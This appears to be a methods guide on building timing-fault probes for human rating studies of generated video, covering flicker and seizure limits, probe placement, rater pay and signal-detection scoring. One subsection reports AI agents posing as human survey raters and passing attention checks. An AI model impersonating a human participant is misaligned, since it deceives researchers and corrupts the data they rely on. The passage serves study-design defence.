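The human figures probably overstate somewhat how well raters would do in a rating study, because Matsuda and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the damage was easy to see. After choosing a video, each worker learned which one was damaged and rated how well the damage had worked. The researchers dropped a pair if any of its five workers called the damage a complete failure, or if clear-success ratings did not outnumber partial-success ratings. They kept 285 of the 444 reordered pairs and 333 of the 444 static ones.

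More than a third of the reorderings failed the test even though the workers knew what to look for. If people had guessed on all the discarded pairs, their accuracy over the full set would have been about 73 per cent for reordering and 84 per cent for static segments. The true values probably lie between these and the published ones, because some workers must have seen some of the discarded faults.

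Two other choices favoured the human judges. Workers knew which aspect to judge, whereas a rater shown an unannounced probe does not. The researchers removed 227 of 736 workers during the project, partly for low accuracy on pairs that most others got right. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it excludes some of the people whose misses should be counted in an audit.

The videos in *SLVMEval* are very different from generated clips. An edited video already has many cuts, so the few added by moving a segment don't stand out, and viewers have to use the story or the caption to find it. Reordering therefore mainly tests whether people follow events. The test is also slow and allows replays, and a person who can spot a misplaced scene in a 19-minute video may still overlook a misplaced second in a five-second clip. The benchmark also samples its videos at one frame a second. If the workers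 watched these sampled versions, they saw something closer to a slide show, and the results are little evidence of how well people judge smooth movement.

In one comparison with short generated clips, Matsuda and colleagues ranked automatic judges by how well the judges told real videos from generated ones, and again by how well they told real videos from damaged ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. But this test covered only whether a video shows everything in its prompt, so we can't conclude from it whether reordering resembles any fault that generators produce.

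### Scrambled and reversed film

In *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences* (2014), Fairhall, Albi and Melcher cut film clips into pieces, scrambled the pieces within shorter or longer stretches of time, and measured how hard viewers found the result to follow. The difficulty rose in a clear step when those stretches reached about two to three seconds. The psychologists take this as evidence that the brain combines what it sees over periods of about that length.

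Viewers may therefore be able to mentally reassemble a clip if the pieces have not moved far. In the block shuffle from the table above, each block lasts 1.25 seconds and moves by 1.25 or 2.5 seconds, which is around the length at which clips became harder to follow. A milder version that only swaps neighbouring half-second blocks might not confuse anyone. But a viewer who understands a scrambled scene can still notice the cuts and object to them.

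In *Ready to Detect a Reversal of Time's Arrow* (2023), Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa showed people 360 short clips of everyday scenes, played forwards or backwards, and asked them to judge the direction as quickly as possible. People mistook 39 per cent of the reversed clips for normal ones, and 9 per cent of the normal clips for reversed ones.

These people knew that some clips ran backwards and had nothing else to judge, so raters who don't expect reversals will probably miss more of them. A missed reversal is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and dropping raters for it would remove many who were paying attention. The errors on normal clips matter too, because raters will sometimes report a reversal in an untouched clip, particularly if the generator has made the movement look odd.

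A team can improve the test by first showing each reversed clip to a few people who know that it may be reversed. If they can't tell whether it is, the clip is useless as a probe. Because this step selects the easiest clips, a high detection rate in the study itself only shows that raters notice the direction of events when it is obvious.

### Flicker across the whole picture

To make a clip flicker evenly, a program multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a factor that rises and falls:

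I′(*t*) = I(*t*)[1 + *m* sin(2π*ft*)].

Here I(*t*) is the pixel's original brightness at time *t* in seconds, *f* is the flicker frequency in hertz (Hz), and *m* is the flicker strength. With *m* = 0.02, the brightness swings between 98 and 102 per cent of its original value. The action, its speed and the order of the frames stay the same.

The frame rate limits *f* because one cycle needs at least two frames, a brighter one and a darker one. A clip at 16 frames a second therefore can't flicker faster than 8 Hz, and one at 24 frames a second can't flicker faster than 12 Hz. If *f* is set above the limit, the clip flickers more slowly than intended. At 16 frames a second, for example, setting *f* to 12 Hz produces a 4 Hz flicker.

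The formula also fails at the limit, 8 Hz for a clip at 16 frames a second, because the sine is zero at every frame and the "flickering" clip is identical to the original. A cosine gives the intended alternation of bright and dark frames. At 7 Hz, the flicker swells and fades twice a second, which adds a second rhythm for raters to notice. Flickering at 4 Hz avoids both problems because each cycle takes exactly four frames.

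Hendrik de Lange in the 1950s and Donald Kelly in the 1960s measured how sensitive people are to flicker at different frequencies. In bright light, people are most sensitive at roughly 10 to 20 Hz, where they can detect a variation of around 1 per cent. Sensitivity falls at lower frequencies and falls steeply at higher ones, until at about 50 or 60 Hz most people see a steady light. Clips at 16 frames a second can't flicker fast enough to reach the most sensitive range, so they will need a somewhat larger *m* than the 1 per cent figure suggests.

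These experiments used plain lights that people watched closely for flicker. Flicker is probably harder to see in a busy, moving picture, and the experiments didn't measure how often untrained raters would mark a generated clip down for it. As with slowed clips, testing several strengths is more useful than testing one. The team could use *m* = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, for example, and keep *f* the same.

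Very weak flicker may be lost when the video is saved. Ordinary video stores brightness in 256 steps, so a 1 per cent change moves a mid-grey pixel by about one step and leaves many dark pixels unchanged. Compression may then remove some of the remaining flicker. The team should therefore measure the flicker in the finished file. *From Retouched Images to Paired Videos* (2026) gives a suitable measure, which takes the average red, green and blue values of each frame and averages their absolute changes between consecutive frames. For *m* = 0.02, a clip that alternates between bright and dark frames around an average brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, should give 2 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.02.

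The same paper warns that this measure can't separate flicker from real movement, since a white van driving into view also changes the averages. A frozen clip scores zero, the best possible score for flicker. The measure is therefore useful for comparing a probe with its own untouched clip, but not for comparing clips with different amounts of movement.

### Flicker in one place, and jitter

Whole-screen flicker looks like a faulty lamp, and *LongVQUBench* (2026) describes it in real recordings as a mismatch between the camera's frame rate and the frequency of the lighting. Generators have no lamps or shutters, so their faults seem more likely to affect part of the picture, such as grass that shimmers or a shirt pattern that changes from frame to frame.

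*SceneTether* (Minar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a local fault of this kind in generators that animate a photograph for minutes at a time. During development, limiting how much of the latest frames the generator could use caused brief "pop-ins", in which parts of the scene suddenly reappeared. Pop-ins can occur without changing the picture's overall brightness.

*PROVE* (2026), a benchmark for software that removes objects from images and videos, describes a simple way to create local flicker. The researchers outline a region, choose some frames at random and blur only that region in those frames. They blur more frames to make the fault stronger. For each video, they keep the choice of frames consistent across all strengths, so that a stronger version doesn't affect quite different moments. A probe can use the same method on a patch of hair, leaves or brickwork. To imitate a pop-in,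 the team can instead replace the region for a few frames with the same region from half a second later.

Blurring spreads light around without adding or removing much, so local flicker hardly changes the frame's average colour, and the measure from *From Retouched Images to Paired Videos* will tend to miss it. In *PROVE*, two existing measures of timing quality also missed the blurred regions, along with dropped and replaced frames. Raters could be especially valuable here if they can see the fault.

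The choice of frequency is different for fine detail. In 1966, John Robson measured how well people see striped patterns whose contrast changes over time. Sensitivity to broad stripes was highest at intermediate frequencies, as it is for plain lights, while sensitivity to fine stripes was highest at low frequencies and fell as the flicker became faster. A fine texture that changes once or twice a second may therefore be easier to see than one that changes eight times a second. Raters also have to be looking at the flickering region, so it should be on or near the main subject unless the team wants to know whether raters check the background.

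Jitter shifts and rotates each frame independently by a random amount, typically up to 6 pixels and 2 degrees. The result resembles the camera shake that *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* describes in generators rewarded too strongly for motion. The term is not standard, and in *VQAThinker* it means replacing some frames with others.

The rotation changes the picture more than the shift does. In an 832 × 480 picture, the corners are 480 pixels from the centre, so a 2-degree rotation moves them almost 17 pixels. Two neighbouring frames can differ by up to 4 degrees, or about 34 pixels at the corners, which is far more than the 6 pixels in the recipe. A team that wants a mild probe should reduce the rotation first.

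Jitter can also cause dynamic degree to count a still photograph as a dynamic clip. The largest shifts are near the corners, and the rotation alone should put about 40 per cent of the sampled pairs over the 11.25-pixel threshold, which would probably be enough. A jittered probe tests whether raters can tell such shaking from real movement.

Shifting and rotating frames to make a clip shake leaves empty strips at the edges, which raters would recognise immediately. With these settings, the team has to enlarge the picture by about 9 per cent and crop it to hide the strips. Rotating a digital picture also softens it slightly. The untouched clip should therefore get the same enlargement and crop, plus one small fixed rotation, so that the two versions differ only in whether the picture shakes.

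If a probe combines several faults, the team can't tell which one the raters noticed, even though the mixture may look more like a bad generated clip. *CreativeVR* (2025), which trains software to repair generated and real video, applies about two kinds of timing damage to each clip at its light setting and up to four at its strong one. Mixing faults suits training because the software has to cope with any combination.

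### Limits that protect raters from seizures

Flashing pictures can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, some of whom don't know they have it. An online study can't screen for this reliably, and a specific warning about flicker would tell raters what to look for. The safest course is to keep every probe within the published limits on flashing.

Criterion 2.3.1 of the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) bars web pages from flashing more than three times in any one second unless the flashes are weak or small enough. A flash is a pair of opposite changes in brightness, such as a rise followed by a fall. It counts if each change is at least 10 per cent of the screen's maximum brightness and the darker state is below 80 per cent of the maximum. Flashes involving saturated red have a separate, stricter definition.

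Under WCAG, flashes are small enough to be safe if they cover no more than a quarter of any 10-degree field of view. On a 1024 × 768 screen, a rectangle of 341 × 256 pixels counts as 10 degrees, and a quarter of that is about 21,800 pixels. An 832 × 480 clip shown at that scale has nearly 400,000 pixels, so even local flicker can exceed the limit if it covers more than about 5 per cent of the picture.

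ITU's recommendation BT.1702 sets similar limits for television, in absolute units. A flash counts if the brightness changes by at least 20 candelas per square metre and the darker state is below 160. Broadcasters should avoid more than three such flashes a second over more than a quarter of the screen. BT.1702 also treats changes to or from saturated red as potentially harmful whatever their brightness.

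The flicker formula produces one flash per cycle, so a probe at 4 or 8 Hz exceeds three flashes a second and has to stay below the brightness limits instead. The full swing in brightness is 2*m*I. With *m* = 0.05, the swing is less than 10 per cent of the maximum when the darker state is below 80 per cent, and less than 17 candelas per square metre when the darker state is below 160, so the probe satisfies both rules on any screen. The brightness limits apply to the light that leaves the screen. If the program multiplies the stored pixel values instead, the light changes by about 2.2 times as much in relative terms, so *m* should be no more than about 0.02. Clips with large areas of saturated red are best left without flicker.

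These limits leave room for visible probes, since people can detect flicker of around 1 per cent under good conditions, but they rule out strobe effects and repeated black or white frames. *LongVQUBench* uses flicker strengths of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, and describes the strongest as strobe-like. Such clips are harmless when only software processes them, but if the numbers mean the same as *m*, even the mildest flicker is several times too strong to show to people without a check.

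A global shuffle can break the rules without any added flicker. If someone switches on a lamp halfway through a five-second, 80-frame clip, the brightness changes once. After a random shuffle, it changes about 40 times, which amounts to four flashes a second. Clips with fades, explosions, lightning or switched lights are therefore unsuitable for a global shuffle. For other clips, the team can check each finished probe with flash-analysis software, such as the free Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool, before any rater sees it.

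## Placing probes in a rating study

A well-made probe is useless if raters recognise it as a test or can give the right answer without watching the movement. Many studies of generated video already include test items, but raters can pass most of them without noticing timing faults.

### What raters must notice to pass

Checks can be explicit or implicit. An explicit check includes an instruction on what to answer, as in Naderi and Cutler's trapping clips. An implicit check, such as a gold clip or a probe, looks like an ordinary trial, and the rater has to find the answer by watching the clip.

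Even an implicit check may not test whether raters notice timing. Maduabuchi and Wang (2026), in *Event-Driven Video Generation*, tested a way to stop generated objects from moving before anything touches them. In their study, 120 online workers saw two clips side by side and chose the better one for faithfulness to the prompt, overall quality or dynamics. Ten per cent of the assignments were attention checks in which a video didn't match its prompt, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than 20 per cent of these. If the prompt describes a basketball going through a hoop and the video shows someone pouring milk, a worker can spot the mismatch from a single still, so someone whose screen showed no movement could pass every time.

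The researchers also repeated some pairs with the sides swapped, and discarded workers who contradicted themselves on two or more of them. This catches people who always press the same side, but it misses those who always pick the sharper picture and ignore the movement, because their answers are consistent. The rule can also remove careful workers. Workers had to choose one of the clips, so anyone who can't tell two clips apart will contradict themselves about half the time. Repeated pairs are a fairer check when the clips clearly differ.

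Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter check in *Learning to Animate Images from A Few Videos*. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose the best of eight clips animated from the same picture. Each question came with a control question, and the two appeared in random order. In the control, a real video stood beside clearly wrong ones, such as a static video, one with shuffled frames, and one of the same action that didn't match the picture. A worker can rule out the mismatched video from a single frame, but has to notice the lack of motion to reject the static one.

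The researchers kept 488 valid responses and don't say how many they rejected. With ten workers answering each of 64 questions, there should have been 640 responses, so about 24 per cent may have failed the control. If the control had four options, a worker who guessed would pass a quarter of the time. If only guessers failed, the 152 failures would imply about 203 guesses. About 51 of those would have passed by luck, making up a tenth of the valid responses. Recording which wrong video a worker chose would help, since picking the static one suggests a different problem from picking the one that doesn't match.

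*MambaTalk* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested software that animates a speaker's gestures. In its catch trials, participants scored real movement and deliberately distorted movement, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't score the real movement higher. These trials come closest to a probe, but the paper doesn't describe the distortion. If it twisted the limbs, raters might have been able to spot it in a still frame.

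| Check | What a rater has to notice | Is one still enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Message inside the video (Naderi and Cutler) | The words | Yes, if it shows the message |
| Video that doesn't match the prompt (Maduabuchi and Wang) | What is in the picture | Yes |
| Repeated pair with sides swapped (Maduabuchi and Wang) | Any difference that leads to the same choice twice | Yes |
| Real video beside static, shuffled and mismatched ones (Li, Yu and colleagues) | A stopped picture, jumps between frames and the wrong scene | No |
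| Real and distorted movement (Xu and colleagues) | Wrong movement | Depends on the distortion |

Even the last two checks only show that raters notice gross faults. In the main part of the gesture study, 39 participants scored clips from 1 to 5. For smoothness, real movement averaged 4.63, the complete software 4.35, its closest rival 4.21, and a version of the software without one of its main components 1.29. Raters who notice a difference of more than three points may still miss one of 0.14, so a study needs mild probes as well as easy ones.

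### Choosing and disguising the clips

The team should make probes from the untuned generator's clips, after measuring the movement at the place where the fault will go. It can make two versions of each chosen clip, an easy one, such as a full freeze, and a mild one, such as a three-frame freeze or a 20 per cent slowdown. Both versions should come from the same clip because otherwise a difference in detection could be due to the scenes. They should go to different raters because the repeated scene would stand out to anyone who saw both.

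All files should go through the same final encoding and have random names and the same length, frame size and frame rate. The team should remove any sound, because a slowed or shuffled soundtrack would reveal the fault. It also needs to keep the frame rate constant, since some encoding software drops repeated frames to save space, which can leave a frozen clip with far fewer frames than the others.

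Joining the two clips of a pair into one wide video makes them start together and, if playback stalls, stop together. It also prevents raters from comparing the clips' file sizes. But the team has to prepare each pair in both left–right orders, and the picture may be too wide for a small screen.

The scene itself is the most obvious clue to a probe, and matching the files doesn't hide it. The two clips in an ordinary pair from before and after tuning usually show different people or places, while a probe paired with its own untouched clip shows the same scene twice. Raters may soon learn that a repeated scene means one of the clips is damaged.

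One remedy, already suggested for slowed clips, is to put the probe beside a different clip made by the same generator from the same prompt. Call the clip that will be damaged A and its partner B. Half of the raters see the untouched A beside B, and the other half see the damaged A beside B. Nobody sees the same scene twice, and the effect of the fault is

(share choosing A when untouched) − (share choosing A when damaged).

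Suppose each half has 100 raters, and 58 choose the untouched A over B but only 31 choose the damaged version over B. B is the same in both cases, so the fault is the likely cause of the 27-point drop. With groups of this size, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 14 points. This method needs many more raters than comparing the damaged clip directly with the untouched one, but the raters see a pair that looks like all the others.

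*A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) used a similar idea to compare programs that produce gestures for recorded speech. One condition showed an actor's real gestures with the speech they belonged to. Another paired the same gestures with different speech, so raters couldn't identify the mismatched clips from the movement alone. Raters should score both sets about equally on how human the gestures look, but score the mismatched set lower on how well the gestures fit the speech.

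### Pairs without a fault

Raters who have caught a few probes may start to report faults everywhere. To measure this, the study needs pairs in which neither clip has an added fault.

An identical pair shows a clip beside a re-encoded copy of itself. If raters can answer "same", any other answer is a false report of a difference. If they have to choose a side, identical pairs can only show whether raters favour the left or the right. Identical pairs also help disguise probes shown beside their own untouched clips. If a session has equal numbers of both, raters who see the same scene twice can't infer that one version is damaged.

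An equivalent pair consists of two different clips from the same generator. Neither has an added fault, but one may still be better, so preferring it is not a mistake. Researchers can use equivalent pairs to measure how often raters express a preference when the generator hasn't changed. In the split design above, A and B form such a pair for raters who see A untouched.

The table gives a possible 40-pair plan for one rater. At about 20 seconds a pair, the session would take roughly 13 minutes.

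| Kind of pair | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after tuning | 28 | The comparison under study |
| Easy probe beside its untouched clip | 2 | Is the rater watching, and does the screen show movement? |
| Mild probe beside a different clip | 4 | How slight a fault affects the choice? |
| Clip beside a re-encoded copy | 2 | How often does the rater report a difference that isn't there? |
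| Equivalent pair | 4 | How does the untouched version of a mild probe do? |

The team prepares eight pairs for the split design. One group of raters sees the first four with a fault and the other four without, and the second group sees the reverse. Six probes are too few to judge one rater's sensitivity reliably, so most of the information comes from combining many raters' answers. The easy probes are enough to flag raters who may not be watching. The team should not use the mild probes to exclude raters, because if it drops everyone who misses them, it will find that the remaining raters are sensitive.

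### Order, side and instructions

Probes need to be spread through the session, because raters get tired and a single cluster would test them at only one moment. In the 40-pair plan, the first four pairs can be ordinary ones while raters get used to the task. The other 36 can form six blocks of six, each with one probe, one pair without a fault and four ordinary pairs, in random order. Raters could easily learn a fixed pattern, such as a probe in every sixth place. Shuffling all 36 pairs together would put at least two probes next to each other in 62 per cent of sessions. The blocks reduce this to 13 per cent, and the software can reshuffle those sessions. Spacing the probes also limits how many slowed clips raters watch in a row, which could change what speed looks normal to them.

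The faulty clip should appear equally often on the left and the right. If a coin toss decided the side each time, at least five of the six probes would have the fault on the same side in 22 per cent of sessions. A rater who always chose the left could then look highly sensitive or completely insensitive to faults. With three faulty clips on each side, that rater would get half the probes right.

The training examples should teach raters how to play the clips and answer, without showing the probes' faults. If training includes a frozen clip marked "bad", a later frozen probe tests whether raters remember the lesson. The examples can use blur or a missing object instead. If the instructions for the real comparison mention stillness, as Meituan's did for LongCat-Video, the probes should use the same instructions so that the raters' detection rate is relevant to the tuned clips.

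*Animation2Code* (Ji, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) helps to show that raters can see a timing fault and still give more weight to something else. The researchers asked AI models to recreate web animations as code. Sixty-five raters on Prolific then compared pairs of recreations with the original for appearance, timing and overall quality. Across 600 comparisons, each judged by three or four people, raters called the timing equal 9.3 per cent of the time and the appearance equal 6.0 per cent. With ties excluded, they still agreed less about timing than about appearance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 versus 0.81).

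Overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.82 with appearance and 0.73 with timing. Appearance and timing were also correlated with each other at 0.60, and adjusting for this gives partial correlations of about 0.70 for appearance and 0.52 for timing. Timing therefore seems to have affected the overall verdict, but less than appearance did. These raters also had the original to compare with and a separate question about timing. Without the original or that question, raters will probably give timing less weight, so a team that asks only which clip is better may underestimate what its raters can see.

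### When the rater's device freezes the video

A browser plays video from a buffer of downloaded data. If the buffer runs empty, the rater sees a short freeze until more data arrives and the video continues from the same place. If the computer is too slow to draw every frame, the browser skips some to keep time, which makes the movement jerky, like that of a hold-N clip. Either problem can hide a probe by making the untouched clip stutter too, or add a fault to a clip that had none.

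Downloading the whole video before playback, as Naderi and Cutler's system does, prevents stalls caused by the connection but not skipped frames. For each trial, the study page should therefore record the information browsers can provide about when playback started, paused for data and finished, how many frames were dropped, and whether the rater switched to another tab. If a five-second clip took 5.8 seconds to play without the rater pausing it, it probably stalled for about 0.8 seconds.

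The team should decide which trials to exclude before looking at any answers, and apply the same limits to probes and ordinary pairs. The longest acceptable playback stall should be clearly shorter than the mildest freeze in the study. A three-frame freeze at 16 frames a second lasts 0.19 seconds, so a limit of 0.1 seconds would be reasonable. A trial excluded for a stall should not count against the rater, who can continue with the next pair.

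A minimum viewing time is a weaker safeguard. Maduabuchi and Wang required workers to spend at least six seconds before answering, and their clips lasted 5.33 seconds. Both clips could play simultaneously in that time, but watching them one after the other would take almost 11 seconds. A timer also can't detect whether the video was moving.

The playback record doesn't show frames lost over a remote desktop connection, because the browser runs on the remote machine and may report perfect playback. If a rater misses an easy frozen probe but the record shows smooth playback, a remote desktop connection may be the cause.

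### When raters learn to recognise probes

A rater who has seen two frozen clips will probably spot the third more quickly. The detection rate then rises during the session, though the rater's ability to notice an unexpected freeze hasn't changed. The first probe of each kind therefore gives the best estimate of what raters notice unprompted. Suppose 200 raters each see two freezes of the same length, and 120 catch the first but 160 catch the second. The detection rate for the tuned clips is nearer 60 per cent than 80, because most raters would not expect a freeze there. The order of the probe types should vary between raters, so that no type always comes first.

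Using several kinds of fault and new scenes makes probes harder to recognise. Raters who return for a later round should get new probes, though recruiting new raters is safer. Workers can also discuss tasks in online forums, so a set of probes becomes less useful the longer it is used.

Learning can also affect the main comparison, if the probes make raters look for frozen or slow clips in every pair. A team can check this by giving some raters a version of the session without probes. If 56 per cent of verdicts on the real pairs are ties without probes, but only 45 per cent are ties with them, the probes have probably changed how people watch. In that case, the verdicts from the probe-free group better reflect what ordinary viewers notice. The team loses little by including this group, because its verdicts on the real pairs still count.

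### Pay and failed checks

Excluding someone's answers from the analysis is a separate decision from refusing to pay for them. Under Prolific's 2025 rules, researchers could refuse payment over an attention check only if it gave an explicit instruction, such as "select strongly disagree", or contained a nonsensical statement that any reader would reject. In studies longer than about five minutes, a participant had to fail at least two such checks. These rules change, so a team should read the current version before starting a study.

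A probe contains no instruction, and careful raters can miss it. Studies include mild probes to measure how many do. Treating a miss as misconduct would therefore be unfair, and it would encourage raters to report faults they haven't seen. The consent form can say that some videos may have been altered, without describing how, and raters can learn the details afterwards.

A worker who is refused payment can also lose later jobs. Maduabuchi and Wang accepted only people who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Someone with exactly 500 tasks falls below 95 per cent after 26 rejections. The safest arrangement is to pay everyone who finishes the session, keep one or two explicit checks for rare cases of obvious abuse, and use the probes only in the analysis.

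### AI agents posing as raters

Passing an explicit check is no longer strong evidence that a person is answering. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI agent he had built to complete surveys passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. Those checks were survey questions, but a model that can read images could probably also pass video checks, such as a message shown in a clip or a scene that doesn't match its prompt.

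Timing faults are harder for some models to detect because they often receive only a sample of the frames. Ji and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 two frames a second, which for a clip at 16 frames a second could mean frames 0, 8, 16 and so on. Hold-2 and hold-4 clips keep all of these frames, so the model would receive the same pictures from the probe and the untouched clip. A full freeze or a global shuffle would still be obvious. In Li, Gao and colleagues' study of motion collapse, Claude Opus 4.8 likewise marked down full freezes but neither kind of hold. An agent of this kind would look like a careful rater who can't see mild jerkiness.

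This gives little protection against a better-equipped agent. Newer models may take in more frames, and an agent that can run code could compare neighbouring frames and find holds more reliably than a person. Agents can therefore distort the results in either direction. Suppose people catch 75 per cent of the mild probes, but 20 of the 100 raters are agents. The detection rate falls to 60 per cent if the agents miss every probe and rises to 80 per cent if they catch them all.

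The playback record can reveal an agent that reads the video file without playing it, but not one that operates a browser normally. A more dependable check is to run the same session with a small group of people in a supervised room, on similar screens. If their detection rate is very different from the online group's, the team shouldn't rely on the online rate until it knows why.

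## Scoring the answers to probes

A rater who guesses at random between two clips will pick the faulty one half the time, so a team has to work out how many of its raters' correct answers could be luck.

### Pass marks and guessing

If a team drops anyone who fails either of two forced-choice checks, a guesser has a one in four chance (0.5 × 0.5) of staying in the study. Requiring a perfect score on more checks removes more guessers, but it also removes careful people who press the wrong button once. Using more checks and allowing a few mistakes works better. Ten checks have 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, and 56 of those contain at least eight right answers, so a guesser passes an eight-out-of-ten test 5.5 per cent of the time.

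| Pass mark | Passed by a guesser | Passed by a rater who detects 95% of the faults | Passed by a rater who detects 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 77% | 33% |
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 98.8% | 68% |
| 9 of 10 | 1% | 91% | 38% |

The last column shows that using mild probes to exclude raters also removes attentive people. If attentive people detect a 20 per cent slowdown only 80 per cent of the time, a ten-item test of such slowdowns would remove a third of them. Obvious probes are therefore suitable for deciding which raters to exclude, while mild ones are suitable for measurement.

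Ten obvious probes are too many for a 40-pair session because raters would soon start looking for frozen clips. The team could run the ten-item test as a separate qualifying session some days earlier, using real videos, although this also warns raters that clips may freeze. Otherwise, it can keep two easy probes per session and use them to estimate how many raters are guessing, but not which ones.

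### Sensitivity and readiness to report a fault

Some raters catch many faults only because they report faults everywhere. Signal detection theory separates this habit from the ability to detect them. Suppose raters watch one clip at a time and answer "Did this clip freeze?" A "yes" to a frozen clip is a hit, and a "yes" to an untouched clip is a false alarm. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the theory assumes each clip gives the rater an impression of some strength, which is stronger on average when the fault is present. The rater says "yes" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

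If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") and the criterion (*c*) are

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]/2,

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the rater can't tell frozen clips from untouched ones. A negative *c* means that the rater says "yes" readily, and a positive *c* means the opposite.

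| Hypothetical rater | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Ben | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Ana has the higher detection rate, but Ben is better at telling the two kinds of clip apart. A team that looked only at hits would wrongly rank Ana above Ben.

Short sessions make d′ hard to calculate for one person. A rater with no misses has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One common repair is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each type. A perfect record then gives a d′ of 1.93 on two frozen and two untouched clips and 3.38 on ten of each, a difference due only to the number of trials.

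Pooling everyone's answers avoids the problem but can make d′ too low. If Ana and Ben judge equal numbers of clips, their combined rates are 80 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.52, lower than either rater's own. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend pooling only people with similar sensitivity and similar criteria. A team with six probes per rater has little choice but to pool, and should treat the result as a low estimate.

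The formulas also assume that raters' impressions of faulty and untouched clips are both normally distributed with the same spread. Testing this requires graded answers instead of yes-or-no ones. If raters choose from several grades between "certainly froze" and "certainly didn't", each boundary between grades acts as a separate criterion with its own hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting z(*H*) against z(*F*) for these boundaries should give a straight line with a slope of 1 if the assumption holds.

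### Sensitivity in two-choice trials

When raters must say which of two clips is faulty, they can compare the two impressions directly, so a general readiness to report faults no longer matters. If *p* is the share of correct answers and raters favour neither side,

d′ = √2 · z(*p*).

With 96 per cent correct, z is 1.75 and d′ is about 2.5. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* notes that a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76 per cent correct. This is close to the 75 per cent that researchers often use to define a just noticeable difference.

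In Li and colleagues' study, the original also received 96 per cent of the votes against hold-2, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.5. Their confidence interval of 92 to 98 per cent corresponds to a d′ of 2.0 to 2.9, because a few percentage points near the top of the scale change d′ a lot. The 2.5 is only a rough guide to sensitivity, because they asked which clip better followed an instruction and excluded ties.

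Raters often favour one side. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reanalysed published experiments in which people chose between two items shown one after the other. It found that accuracy often depended strongly on which item came first, which the standard model behind the √2 formula does not predict. A related earlier paper, *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010), explains the pattern by supposing that people treat very small differences as no difference and then guess.

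Side bias can hide sensitivity. Suppose raters correctly identify the slowed clip 95 per cent of the time when it is on the left, but 65 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The average is 80 per cent, which gives a d′ of 1.19. But these raters answer "left" for 95 per cent of the faults on the left and 35 per cent of those on the right, so the team can treat the two figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate:

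d′ = [z(0.95) − z(0.35)]/√2 = 1.44.

The gap between the two results is the effect of the side bias, which the simpler formula counts as poor sensitivity.

Fault-free pairs measure how strong the bias is. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, 17 listeners chose among three identical sounds. They picked the first 38 per cent of the time, the second 34 per cent and the third 29 per cent, and 15 of the 17 clearly preferred some position. Twelve also switched between positions more often than chance would predict. In a video study, equivalent pairs (two different clips from the same generator) can measure position bias if half of the raters see each pair with the sides swapped. Any real difference in quality then cancels out, and a share of "left" answers well above or below 50 per cent indicates bias.

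The team also needs equivalent pairs to count false alarms. A forced choice can't provide that count, because the rater must pick one clip as faulty even when neither is, so the team needs a follow-up question such as "Did either clip move unnaturally slowly?" If raters say "yes" for 80 per cent of the pairs that contain a slowed probe and 70 per cent of the equivalent pairs, d′ is only 0.32 despite the high hit rate.

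The fault-free pairs have to resemble the pairs with probes. If the probe appears beside a different clip, raters may mistake an ordinary difference in speed for a fault, so the fault-free pairs must also show two different clips to allow the same mistake. If the probe appears beside its own untouched clip, the fault-free pairs should show a clip beside a re-encoded copy of itself.

### Telling lapses from weak sensitivity

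A low detection rate has more than one possible cause, and the pattern of errors across mild and obvious probes can help to identify it. Researchers describe this pattern with a psychometric function, a curve that relates the size of a fault to the share of correct answers:

ψ(*x*) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)*F*(*x*).

Here *x* is the size of the fault, such as the percentage by which a clip is slowed, and ψ(*x*) is the share of correct answers at that size. The guess rate γ is the share raters would get right by guessing, which is 0.5 with two clips. The lapse rate λ is the share of trials they get wrong however obvious the fault is. *F*(*x*) describes how well raters can see the fault and rises from 0 to 1 as the fault grows. ψ(*x*) therefore rises from γ to 1 − λ.

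Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, use the Weibull function for *F*:

*F*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−(*x*/α)^β).

The threshold α is the fault size at which *F* reaches 63 per cent, and β sets how steeply the curve rises.

A full freeze is a slowdown of 100 per cent, so it can be the top step in a graded series of slowed clips. The table gives the curve's predictions for two hypothetical groups of raters, both with β = 2.

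| Slowdown | Weak sensitivity (α = 30%, λ = 0.01) | Frequent lapses (α = 15%, λ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 63% |
| 20% | 68% | 79% |
| 30% | 81% | 84% |
| 50% | 96% | 85% |
| 100% (full freeze) | 99% | 85% |

Both groups get about 80 per cent right overall. The group with weak sensitivity is almost perfect on full freezes and makes nearly all its errors on mild slowdowns. The other group is better at spotting mild slowdowns but never gets more than 85 per cent right, because sometimes its raters aren't watching or their screens stutter. The team would learn nothing more about inattention or stuttering screens by using milder probes.

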